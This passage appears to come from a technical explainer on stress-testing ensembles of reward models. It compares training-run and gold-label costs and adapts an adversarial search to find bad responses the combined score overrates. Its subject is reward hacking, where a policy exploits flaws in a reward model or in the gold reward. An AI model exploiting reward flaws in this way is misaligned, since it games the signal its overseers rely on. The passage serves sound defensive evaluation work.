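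The reinforcement learning run and the adversarial search in step 5 can go beyond the pool, so they are the parts of the test most likely to reveal combinations of habits like the one in the example. Reinforcement learning against the combined score can also take less work than testing the members separately. With three seeds each, testing five members separately takes 15 training runs and 90,000 gold scores, at the 18,000 per reward model estimated earlier. Testing the combined score takes three runs and 18,000 gold scores, although all five members must then score every response. A developer who has already decided to use the ensemble should therefore do those three runs first, then use solo runs to find which members caused any failure.

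The adversarial search needs only a small change to Bukharin and colleagues' formula. The ensemble's combined score replaces the target model's score, and the outside gold reward replaces the second reward model's. The attacker then has to find bad responses that the combined score overrates, including those that every member overrates. The search depends heavily on the gold reward's accuracy, because the attacker will also exploit the gold reward's mistakes, for instance by writing good answers that it underrates. People should therefore read a sample of the results before the developer rejects the ensemble.
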